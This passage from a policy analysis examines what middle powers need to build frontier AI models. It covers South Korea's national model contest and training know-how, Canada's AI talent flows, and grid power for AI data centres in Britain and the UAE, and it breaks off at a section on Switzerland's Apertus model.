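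The engineers more than tripled the training speed without buying anything. Pretraining A.X K1 on 1,536 chips would have taken about 157 days at the first speed and about 49 at the last. An experienced team might never have tried the slow settings, but a team in a country that had just bought its first large cluster easily could.

### What else the engineers had to know

*Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes several ways a model can stop learning properly during training. One involves the router, which decides which experts process each token. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts early on, they get more training and improve faster, so it sends them even more and the rest learn almost nothing. Motif had several safeguards against this, but the balance between experts still occasionally collapsed in some early layers. The engineers then replaced the faulty router's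 settings with those from a healthy neighbouring layer, and training recovered.

Some failures are harder to see because an expert can keep receiving its share of tokens while contributing less and less to the answer, so Motif also monitored the strength of each expert's output. In early experiments, a standard method for keeping certain values from growing too large had slowly shrunk other weights towards zero, so the engineers had to change how the method divided its corrections.

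The same technique can fail for one team and work for another. SK Telecom tried sliding-window attention, in which some of a model's layers use only nearby text, which saves a lot of computation. It worked in small experiments but behaved unreliably in trial runs with long texts, so the company dropped it. Motif used it in three quarters of its layers and passed data between chips differently in those layers. SK Telecom also rejected Muon, a newer method for updating weights, because it slowed training too much in the company's software. Motif used Muon throughout, with its own code for sharing the work among chips. However, SK Telecom had only about four months to develop A.X K1, and Motif worked later and on newer chips.

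All of these lessons are now public, which should save the next country a lot of time. But SK Telecom had DeepSeek's published methods and still had to find out which of them worked on its own cluster. The lessons also come from models trained with around 10²⁴ operations, and a run a hundred times larger would probably raise new problems.

### What the contest can show

From the first evaluation to the second, the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world narrowed from 19 to 16 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The ministry presented this as a success, although the best Korean model in August was Motif 3, which it had just eliminated. The gap for Upstage's model, the best of the remaining three, was about 26 points. The August scores also used criteria that Artificial Analysis announced in late June, so they may not be strictly comparable with January's.

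Even a real improvement of three points would be weak evidence about know-how, because several things changed at once. The teams had more and newer chips, more experience and different staff. Foreign companies had published better methods and data in the meantime. The contest had no control group, such as a team that got more chips but learned nothing.

Comparing the teams within the August round is more informative. Kan and colleagues describe Motif as a company of fewer than 30 people that had raised $17 million and used 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, about as many as the government was providing in the first half of the year. They estimate that computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. By the formula above, its pretraining took about 10²⁴ operations, half as many as A.X K1's. Yet Motif 3 scored 12 points more than SK Telecom's newer and larger A.X K2, and 16 more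 than LG's model. Those two teams had far richer parent companies, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the difference.

Know-how is the most plausible explanation, though not the only one. Motif may have concentrated on the kinds of task that the index measures, which would fit its poor results with users. It also had relevant experience to draw on, since its founders came out of Moreh, a Korean company that makes software for AI computing, in February 2025. But Motif released its first pretrained model, with only 2.6 billion weights, in June of that year. So a small group with the right background can apparently learn to train a good open-weight model in little more than a year. At this scale, a country with a few such groups seems able to remove the know-how bottleneck fairly quickly.

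LG's later progress supports this. In November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its August entry. According to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026), LG reported that the model had improved by more than 70 per cent across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks. The model scored 74.6 on one test of office automation, almost level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. However, these are LG's own measurements, and Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models. LG also cut the model's languages from ten to two, so part of the gain may have come from specialising.

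None of this has brought Korea close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November 2026. Motif 3's score of 47 is 72 per cent of that, and reaching 95 per cent would take a score of about 62. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, nonetheless said in December that a project for free public AI services had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign products. ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reports that SK Telecom, Kakao and KT will launch the services on 15 December, using Korean models. Both percentages could be right, because a chatbot that answers everyday questions about government services doesn't need to match Fable on difficult software tasks. This makes "95 per cent of the leading models" a poor target unless the government also specifies the test.

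### The frontier programme and the dispute over the contest

The government has decided that the contest will not be enough to reach the frontier. In October it confirmed a separate programme with a proposed budget of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), ten times the contest's budget. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) describes a plan to invest this as equity, possibly through a special company, with private investors matching the public money. The programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after the ministry chooses the contest's two winners. Each winner can then join the programme or develop its own model for particular industries.

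About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data. That uses up the whole sum, so the companies would presumably have to pay for salaries and training. If a team left the new chips on settings as poor as SK Telecom's first ones for A.X K1, it would lose about two thirds of their potential output, equivalent to more than 2.6 trillion won's worth of chips. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation* lists 4.6 trillion won for developing talent as well as for chips and data infrastructure, but does not break down the total.

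The government has given conflicting accounts of why it needs the new programme. In August the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Korea had narrowed the gap with the leading models. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion over sovereign model* reports that by October he was saying the gap had widened since Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April. The second account supports his request for ten times as much money, but it may still be more accurate, because a public index leaves out restricted models such as Mythos.

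Critics doubt that Korea needs both projects. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the other project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying for the same data twice. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy," as quoted in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). He rejects the excuse that AI changed unexpectedly, since American and Chinese models were already improving when the contest began.

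Bae replies that many industries need a cheap, secure and specialised model more than a huge one. That is a good reason to keep funding smaller models, but not necessarily to keep eliminating the teams that make them. Ryu concedes that the contest stigmatised the losers, though he credits it with getting companies to build models when few were trying. The companies themselves told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling their resources. Chips are fairly simple to pool, but to share know-how, engineers who have spent a year competing would have to be persuaded to work together.

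The ministry plans to choose the new programme's members through open applications, so Motif could presumably apply. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave Korea first to find the money and chips it needs.

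## Skilled people: Canada's researchers and where they work

Canada has trained many people who could strengthen a small team like Motif's, including some of the inventors of modern AI. But several of the best known did their most important later work for American companies, and Canada still has no frontier developer.

### From a Toronto laboratory to Google

Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist, moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military funding. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supported his work on neural networks when few others thought they were promising. Yoshua Bengio built another research group in Montreal, and Richard Sutton later started one in Alberta that worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

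In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network to recognise objects in photographs. It got about 15 per cent of the images wrong in the field's main contest, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best entry. The result persuaded many researchers that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was the approach to pursue.

The three then set up a company with no products and auctioned it among large technology firms. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, although it might have gone higher, because the three wanted to work at Google. Google completed the purchase in March 2013. Hinton divided his time between Google and Toronto, while Sutskever moved to California and helped found OpenAI in 2015. Another OpenAI founder, Andrej Karpathy, had studied in Toronto and Vancouver. David Silver took his doctorate in Alberta and then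 led the work at Google's DeepMind in London on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go.

### The 2017 strategy and Cohere

In 2017 the federal government committed C$125 million to a national AI strategy, often described as the world's first. The money paid for research chairs and supported three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The idea was to keep professors in Canada, where they would attract students. *The State of AI in Canada* (Cohen, 2026) credits the institutes with much of the country's early lead but argues that other countries now invest far more.

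American companies opened laboratories near the same professors. Google expanded in Toronto, Meta and Microsoft expanded in Montreal, and DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton. Researchers could therefore join an American company without leaving Canada, which helped the local economy but gave Canada little control over the work. DeepMind closed its Edmonton office in 2023.

Cohere is the main Canadian company building large language models. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, who had all studied at the University of Toronto, founded it in Toronto in 2019. Cohere has also benefited from the training its people received at American companies. Gomez helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, while he was an intern at Google, and Frosst worked with Hinton in Google's Toronto laboratory. In 2025 Cohere hired Joelle Pineau,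 a McGill University professor who had led a large part of Meta's AI research.

Cohere also recruits abroad. It has offices in cities such as San Francisco and London, and its combination with Germany's Aleph Alpha adds a German team. Cohere's models fall short of the frontier, so few of its staff are likely to have worked on a frontier training run unless they did so at a previous employer.

### Three groups that rankings combine

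"AI talent" can mean at least three groups. Published researchers invent and test methods. A much smaller number of engineers have run training jobs on tens of thousands of chips. The wider AI workforce mostly builds products with existing models or analyses data. Some people belong to more than one group, but a country can have many published researchers and almost nobody who has run a frontier training job.

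Rankings tend to obscure this. BCG (2026) scores countries on talent by averaging their share of the 2,000 leading AI researchers, their share of the 300 leading AI institutions and the number of people with AI job titles on LinkedIn. It identifies the leading researchers by their publications. The job-title count gives the same weight to an engineer who has kept 50,000 chips working together for three months and a new graduate who builds chatbots.

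These engineers are the scarcest group for a country that wants to build a frontier model, but nobody has published a count of them. Companies disclose little about their training teams, so the best evidence comes from the credits that a few developers have released. OpenAI's 2023 credits for GPT-4 named around 20 core contributors to pretraining and many more people who worked on data, hardware and software.

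If ten companies have trained frontier models, and each has employed between 50 and 200 people with direct experience of those training runs, then between 500 and 2,000 people worldwide have that experience. Both inputs are guesses, but even 5,000 would be tiny compared with the number of published researchers.

### Where researchers work

Canada has no obvious shortage of published researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, uses counts from the British company Zeki. Zeki counted 31,450 leading AI authors and inventors in Canada in 2025 and 220,520 in the United States. Canada had more relative to its population, with 76 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States and 50 in Britain.

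Canada had about a seventh as many authors and inventors as the United States but only a thirteenth as many AI models. By the end of 2025, Stanford HAI had counted 125 models from Canada and 1,618 from the United States. The count includes small models, so it doesn't show how many Canadians can train a large one.

The main sources of migration data identify AI talent in very different ways.

| Data | Who counts | Main weakness | Canada in 2025 |
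|---|---|---|---|
| Zeki | People outside China who have contributed to research, datasets or new models | Misses engineers whose employers keep their work secret | About 85 more people left than arrived |
| LinkedIn | Members whose profiles list AI skills or an AI job | Misses people without a profile and treats beginners and experts alike | A small net gain |
| BCG | Graduates who list at least one AI-related skill, such as data science or neural networks | Same as LinkedIn | A sharp fall in arrivals of graduates generally |

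The figure of 85 comes from Stanford HAI's net flow for Canada, which is −7.1 averaged over twelve months. All the published values are multiples of one twelfth, so they are almost certainly monthly averages of whole-number counts. A loss of 7.08 people a month is 85 a year. That is only 0.3 per cent of the Canadians in the data, though Canada had a strong inflow around 2020. The loss could still be serious if the 85 included several people who know how to run a large training job.

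LinkedIn's data, which cover many more people, show a net gain for Canada instead. In one chart, Stanford HAI puts it at 1.23 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members, slightly above the American figure, though another chart in the same chapter appears to put it at only 0.07. Canada may well be gaining people who use AI at work while losing some of those who invent it.

All three sources count people by where they work, whoever employs them, so a Google researcher in Toronto counts towards Canada's total. The published figures also don't record where people trained, so they can't show how many of Canada's own graduates leave, which is what Canadians ask most often.

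### The fall in moves to the United States

The most widely repeated finding in the 2026 index is that far fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the index, reports a fall of 89 per cent since 2017 and 80 per cent in the last year. If that were literally true, it would be a great opportunity for countries like Canada.

But the chart illustrating the claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall sharply even when arrivals hardly change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 500 leave, for a net gain of 500. If 950 arrive the next year and 850 leave, the net gain drops to 100, a fall of 80 per cent, although arrivals have fallen by only 5 per cent.

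If the figures are again read as monthly, the American net gain was about 3,900 people a year at its peak in 2022 and 312 in 2025. Arrivals probably fell, since Stanford HAI also reports that movement in both directions has declined and more people are staying in their own country or region. Fortune (2026) points out that the United States still gained more people than it lost.

Some of the decline may also come from how Zeki collects its data. People often update their online profiles months after they move, and Stanford HAI explains that Zeki keeps them in their last known country until they do. Recent moves in every direction will therefore look rarer than they were. Zeki smooths the figures over twelve months, but this doesn't correct for moves that haven't been recorded yet.

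BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) found a much smaller change. About 315,000 people with AI skills moved between countries in 2025, 12 per cent fewer than in 2024. The United States became somewhat less popular with this group but remained its top destination. Both results could be right, because BCG's group is much broader than Zeki's, but an 80 per cent fall in arrivals in one year seems unlikely.

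### Why people leave

Pay clearly affects where researchers work. Hinton has said that he sold the company partly because he needed money for his family, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which no university can match. But Hinton stopped the auction while bids were still rising, so at some point he cared more about which employer he chose than about the price.

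A shortage of chips doesn't explain the sale to Google well, because the 2012 network trained on just two gaming chips in less than a week. It is a better explanation today. Cohen puts Canada's share of the world's AI compute at 0.7 per cent in late 2023, while Canada has nearly 5 per cent of the 658,000 people Zeki has identified. By that comparison, a researcher in Canada has about a seventh of the average compute. The true gap is probably smaller, since Zeki leaves out China's researchers while the compute figure includes China's chips.

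However, American universities are short of chips too, and their researchers also leave for companies. Many of the researchers who move from Canada to the United States are really leaving a university for a company, and most of the companies are American. According to Fortune, investors funded 1,953 new AI companies in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The Vector Institute's *Ontario AI snapshot 2025-26* (2026) reports substantially more new and relocating AI companies in the province than the year before, but few of them are likely to need anyone who can train a frontier model.

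Colleagues probably matter as much as chips when engineers choose where to work. An ambitious engineer has good reason to join a team with experienced people to learn from. The effects of colleagues, chips and pay are hard to separate, since the companies with the best colleagues tend to have the most chips and the highest pay.

Visas are the weakest explanation for why Canadians leave. A trade agreement lets Canadian citizens take many technical jobs in the United States without entering the lottery for the usual H-1B work visa. Visas matter more for foreigners who might choose Canada over the United States. In 2023 Canada offered work permits to people who already held H-1B visas, and it reached its limit of 10,000 applications within two days.

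In 2025, the United States tightened its visa rules and put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications. BCG found that Canada still fell from the top three destinations for graduates to seventh place, while the United States increased its share. Canada had also tightened its own immigration rules, which may have contributed to its fall, but the result suggests that Canada can't rely on American restrictions to bring it researchers.

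Slow adoption of AI could also drive people and startups abroad, according to an announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). This makes sense for founders, who need customers nearby. It is less convincing for people who want to train frontier models, because they need an employer with a very large cluster, however much AI Canadian banks and hospitals buy.

### People who stayed and the recruitment programmes

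Some of the most sought-after researchers have stayed in Canada or come back. Bengio remained in Montreal and Sutton in Edmonton. Gomez built Cohere in Toronto after working at Google, and David Duvenaud returned to the University of Toronto after a period at Anthropic. Pay doesn't decide everything, then, but these are famous cases and weak evidence of what a typical engineer would do. Keeping a researcher also doesn't always mean keeping the company. Element AI, which Bengio helped found in Montreal, sold itself to the American firm ServiceNow in 2020.

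Canada's recent programmes mostly target researchers. In December 2025 the government announced C$1.7 billion over 12 years to bring more than 1,000 researchers to Canada, in AI and many other fields. That averages at most about C$1.7 million per researcher over the 12 years, including laboratories and students. That much might well attract an excellent professor, but it could not compete with a frontier company's offer to an experienced engineer.

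A new national AI strategy followed in June 2026. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* reports that the number of CIFAR-funded AI chairs will rise from 143 to nearly 200. The extra chairs will train more students, but Canada already has many researchers of this kind. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the strategy as a move away from the earlier focus on research and talent. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* emphasizes getting workers and smaller firms to use AI.

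Government measures that help employers may be the more useful ones for building models. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Carney government announces national AI strategy* lists faster entry for skilled workers, a public supercomputer, easier access to growth capital and government contracts for Canadian AI companies. Faster entry helps only after a company has made an offer that someone wants to accept. The supercomputer could give people in Canada experience of larger training runs if one team can use most of it for weeks at a time. Public machines usually serve many research groups at once, which is fairer, but nobody would learn to run a frontier training run that way.

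Even good policies have limits, because people can leave. Woodward and Rogoyski consider most states unable to control where talented people work or to train models at the leaders' pace.

### Whether a few dozen people would be enough

Canada may not need to reverse its brain drain if a few dozen experienced people are enough to lead a frontier project. The GPT-4 credits and Motif's small team give this idea some support. Hiring 50 such engineers at $5 million a year each would cost $250 million a year, a huge sum for a research council but a small part of what a frontier developer spends. It would also be far more than South Korea offered its contestants for recruiting abroad.

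I think this objection is mostly right about the numbers. But Motif's training run was about a hundredth the size of a frontier one, and OpenAI's core contributors had a large organisation around them. A rival could also badly damage a team of 50 by hiring five or six of the right people. And the 50 would be hard to recruit one at a time, because each would want to know who else was coming and whether the chips had arrived. A country that already has its chips probably still needs a well-known leader who can bring a group along, as Hinton did when he took two students to Google.

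AI that does research could further reduce the need for these people. If AI took over 26 per cent of a 100-person team's work, the share that Anthropic estimated for Claude in August, and everything else stayed the same, 74 people could do the rest. But each of them would be responsible for more of the result, so losing one would set the team back more.

Which effect matters more depends on the tasks that AI takes over. Finding the fastest settings for a cluster, which SK Telecom's engineers did by hand, has a clear measure of success, so AI agents may soon do much of it. Deciding whether to stop an expensive run because something looks slightly wrong is harder to test and depends more on experience. A country with no experienced engineers would have to trust an AI's advice on such decisions without being able to judge it well. It would also need continued access to a model good enough to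 give that advice.

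## Electricity: Britain and the United Arab Emirates compared

A team with good engineers and thousands of chips can't train anything without a building that has enough electricity. Britain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both want to host large AI sites. In Britain, a developer may have to wait until the 2030s for a grid connection. The UAE is building power stations and data centres together, and plans to open the first part of a one-gigawatt cluster less than two years after announcing it. But Iran attacked data centres in the UAE in March 2026.

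### What a large AI site needs

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large power station. An AI cluster runs day and night, so it needs firm power, meaning power available at any hour. Solar panels alone can't provide that. To get one gigawatt around the clock, the Emirati state companies Masdar and EWEC are combining 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries that could supply the full gigawatt for 19 hours. The project costs $6.1 billion, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

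High-voltage lines carry the power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. If lines further back in the grid have no spare capacity, the network company has to strengthen them first, which can take longer than building the data centre. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site also needs cooling, which uses more power. In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), the British government asks new sites to use at most 1.3 units of electricity in total for each unit that reaches the computers. At that ratio, a site with a one-gigawatt connection has about 770 megawatts for its computers.

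The developer also needs permission to build. Decisions on the largest projects in England should take about 18 months but often take longer, according to the British technology ministry's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (DSIT, 2025).

A country's total generation is a poor guide to whether a particular site can get power. On windy days, Scotland can generate more electricity than the lines to England can carry, while data centres near London wait for a connection. A developer needs to know how many megawatts the grid can deliver at a given site by a given date. The United States has much cheaper power than Britain but also has a long queue for connections.

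### Waiting for the British grid

Nscale, a British data-centre company, planned to finish a site at Loughton in Essex in early 2027, with 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The site would have needed 50 megawatts initially and up to 90 later. Britain's peak demand on one recent day was 45 gigawatts, according to Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs*, so the site would initially have added about 0.1 per cent. But the local network operator reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s.

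Microsoft, the only customer so far, withdrew in autumn 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* attributes this to concerns about power, but Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK* notes that the original newspaper report gave no reason for the decision. The delay would have been reason enough to withdraw, since chips bought for 2027 would be badly outdated by 2032.

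Loughton is one of many sites in the queue. About 315 data-centre projects are waiting for connections totalling 73 gigawatts, and data centres with about 2 gigawatts are already connected. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) takes these figures from a consultation by the energy regulator, Ofgem. The requests far exceed the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts, so developers will never build most of the projects. Many apply speculatively because holding a place is cheap. Ofgem has proposed charging them between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept an offer, or at least £237.5 million for a one-gigawatt site.

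Removing weak projects helps only if the remaining ones then connect sooner. The grid operator has cut the overall queue, which also includes power stations and batteries, from more than 700 gigawatts to 283. Yet 210 of the 340 projects with protected connection dates will have their date or connection point changed, according to Anthony's *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (GridteamAI, 2026). Ofgem also wants to let customers build more of their own connections. This could save one or two years, but only where the wider network needs no strengthening, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Speeding Up UK Grid Connections* (2026). It probably would not solve the problem at Loughton, which Nscale calls "London-wide".

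### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British government has named five AI Growth Zones, places that should be able to support data centres of more than 500 megawatts. It promises them priority for spare grid capacity, help with planning and, from April 2027, cheaper electricity. The discount is largest in Scotland, at up to £24 per megawatt-hour, because a data centre there can use wind power that the grid can't carry south. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects the whole package to shorten the wait for power by up to five years.

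Announcements have run well ahead of construction. In the North East zone, the government spoke of up to £20 billion of investment. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that this was an estimate of what it would cost to use the site's electricity supply, and that nobody had committed the money. The blogger europeanpowell points out in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone. The blogger, a critic of the programme, advised on Spotlight's report, but the finding about the £20 billion comes from the ministry's answer to an information request.

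Lanarkshire, in Scotland, has made more progress. techUK's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* describes £8.2 billion of private investment and more than 500 megawatts of on-site generation within four years, which would avoid part of the grid problem. By August 2026 the developer had secured £300 million, less than 4 per cent of the £8.2 billion, to expand one existing data centre and build another (Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*).

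OpenAI paused its British project, Stargate UK, in April. It said it would proceed when "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The company had agreed only to explore using up to 8,000 chips at first. At Loughton's ratio of power to chips, these would need about 17 megawatts, and even electricity that cost 25 US cents more per kilowatt-hour would add less than $40 million a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, so the price of power was probably not the whole reason. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* quotes a former government technology official who also points to OpenAI's planned stock market listing and to shortages of advanced chips. Nobody had applied for planning permission to expand the one site the partners had named.

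In October 2026 the British government added the Data Centre Covenant. Developers that meet its tests on matters such as energy costs and local benefits may qualify as "strategic". The grid operator could then reserve capacity for them, and a few could run temporary generators on site while they wait (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained*, 2026). But the government has yet to define "strategic" (Legal 500, *Power For A Promise*, 2026). If the definition is broad, strategic sites will have to queue behind one another for capacity.

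### Abu Dhabi's five-gigawatt campus

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to five gigawatts of data centres near Abu Dhabi. Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and others. The cluster's first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026 but had not by late October. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the five-gigawatt campus was "now under construction" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)), but The National describes everything after the first gigawatt as still only planned.

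Construction has been fast. Within about a year of the announcement, the builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and begun installing equipment, according to an executive of the developer, Khazna, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The executive has an interest in reporting fast progress, but the claim is specific enough for visitors to check.

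The UAE doesn't have enough spare power for the Stargate campus. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 3. Stargate's first gigawatt would need almost three times as much as all of today's data centres, and the full campus would need a quarter of current national consumption. State companies are therefore building new supply, including a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. The state plans the power stations, the lines and much of the demand together, and The National considers this coordination harder for rivals to copy than the cheap energy.

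| | Britain | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price for a large user | About four times the American price | Low, probably under 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Wait for power at a large new site | Several years, and more than ten in some cases | Under two years planned for Stargate's first 200 megawatts |
| Data centres running | About 2 gigawatts | Average use of about 0.34 gigawatts in 2025 |
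| Largest plans | 6 gigawatts for AI by 2030 | 5 gigawatts, of which 1 is under construction |

The British price comparison comes from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, and is cited in *Data centres*, a briefing for Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The Emirati price is a rough guide based on Abu Dhabi's ordinary industrial rates, and Stargate may well have negotiated its own rate. The figures for the longest British waits come from Weightmans' *Grid Connections And Grid Reform In The UK* (2026).

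Britain has more data centres running today than the United Arab Emirates, but most are too small for large AI clusters. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* counted almost 190 British sites in April 2026, of which 77 per cent had less than 10 megawatts of capacity. It projected that total capacity would reach 4.9 gigawatts by 2030 if developers built only the projects with planning permission. The pipeline has grown since then, and a September count in ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* found 173 unfinished projects with more than 14 gigawatts. But that count covers planning, and a project can have permission to build without a date for receiving power.

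### Whether price or waiting time matters more

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If each kilowatt-hour costs 10 US cents more in one country than in another, the site's electricity costs $876 million more a year there.

The cost of the site is also enormous. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives a similar figure for all five gigawatts, but the resulting $6 billion per gigawatt could not pay for the chips. Loughton's budget of £2 billion for 50 to 90 megawatts supports the higher cost, since it works out at £22 billion to £40 billion per gigawatt, or about $30 billion to $53 billion.

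If the owner has already bought everything and the $30 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, each year of waiting wastes $6 billion, nearly seven times the annual cost of the more expensive power. The buildings will last longer than five years, which lowers the loss, but the owner also pays interest, which raises it.

However, a delay happens once and the owner pays for electricity every year, so the fairer comparison uses the site's whole life.

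| Extra price per kilowatt-hour | Extra cost per year | Extra cost over five years | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $0.26 billion | $1.3 billion | Under 3 months |
| 10 cents | $0.88 billion | $4.4 billion | About 9 months |
| 25 cents | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | About 22 months |

The true gap between Britain and the UAE is probably between 15 and 25 cents, so price would matter more than a one-year delay. But Loughton faces a delay of at least three years, which makes waiting time the larger problem there. The Scottish discount is worth about 3 cents. If the Growth Zones shortened the wait by just one year instead of the promised five, that would help a developer more than four times as much as the discount.

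These calculations assume that the site runs at full power. DSIT's estimate that a 500-megawatt site could save up to £80 million a year implies that it runs at about three quarters of full power, which would make price matter less. Waiting also matters less to a developer that hasn't bought its chips yet, because it can order newer ones later, but it would still lose the time. A company that can choose any country may go where it can get both cheap power and an early connection.

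### Training abroad

A country without enough power can train its models abroad, because training doesn't need to happen near a model's users. Nscale and Microsoft are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. The finished model is also easy to bring home. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, which take up about one terabyte at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

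Britain may be able to carry out a single large training run at home. If the chips planned for Loughton worked at a fifth of their rated speed, about what SK Telecom achieved, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly 100 days. A 50-megawatt site could therefore train a model that counts as frontier under Californian law. The strongest models now take more operations than that, and their developers need much more power to run experiments and answer users.

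When a developer trains a model abroad, the host government could cut the power in a shortage or stop the weights from leaving the country. The site's operator could also refuse service. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes how Ukrainian naval drones lost their connection near Crimea in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate the Starlink satellite network there. A developer that regularly saves its progress at home would lose only days of work if it lost access to the site, but it would still have to find another one. It also has to trust foreign staff not to steal the weights.

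Running a model abroad is riskier than training it there, because a hospital that relies on the model needs it every day. In 2025, DSIT accepted that other countries would handle some of Britain's AI work. A year later, HM Treasury wrote that Britain "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas", mentioning the health service and defence. The two positions are compatible if Britain trains abroad and keeps enough capacity at home for essential services.

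The June suspension showed that hosting a site doesn't give a country control over the models on it. According to an Atlantic Council essay (2026), this is because legal authority follows the company that owns the model. Britain would therefore be better placed than Abu Dhabi if a British company trained its models in Norway, because Britain would have authority over the company and Norway would have authority only over the site.

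### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain, and disrupted their power supply. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. Khazna says its own data centres kept running throughout.

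In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and showing a map of its supposed location. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. The UAE got its chips through its ties to the United States, and those ties also made its data centres a target.

According to Reuters' sources, officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across the country, possibly with some facilities underground or inside mountains. They are also considering air defences and extra backup power. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the campus out would make it harder for one attack to destroy everything, but would reduce the UAE's advantage in electricity because each site would need its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. Large training runs would also be less efficient, because chips that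 are far apart exchange data more slowly.

On the earlier figures, power that is 10 cents cheaper saves $876 million a year, and a year-long shutdown costs $6 billion. An annual shutdown risk of about 15 per cent would therefore cancel out the saving. For an attack that destroyed the whole $30 billion site, an annual risk of 3 per cent would be enough. Nobody can estimate these risks well, but after March 2026 a lender could hardly dismiss a 3 per cent risk.

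### Other reasons for the UAE's speed

The UAE builds faster for reasons besides its grid, so the comparison can't show how much a better grid alone would speed up Britain. The UAE has far more state money ready to invest. According to the Atlantic Council essay, whose author works for an Abu Dhabi investment firm, the sovereign fund Mubadala alone put $12.9 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. The Emirati state can also route power lines with little public debate, while British developers face local opposition and elected councils. Britain could copy some of the UAE's joint planning of power and data centres, but probably not the political system that makes that planning so quick.

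The UAE also needs American permission to import advanced chips. It got access to them in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Its exemption from individual chip licences runs until about April 2027. If the United States let the exemption lapse, the UAE could have new power stations ready before it had the chips to use their electricity.

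## Training data: Switzerland's Apertus model

Switzerland already had the chips and electricity for a large training run when it set out to build its own language model, Apertus. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and runs on hydropower. The team trained only on openly available text, left out websites whose owners opted out, and published its methods and results. Apertus is therefore a good case for examining whether a shortage of training data holds a middle power back.

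### What the team built

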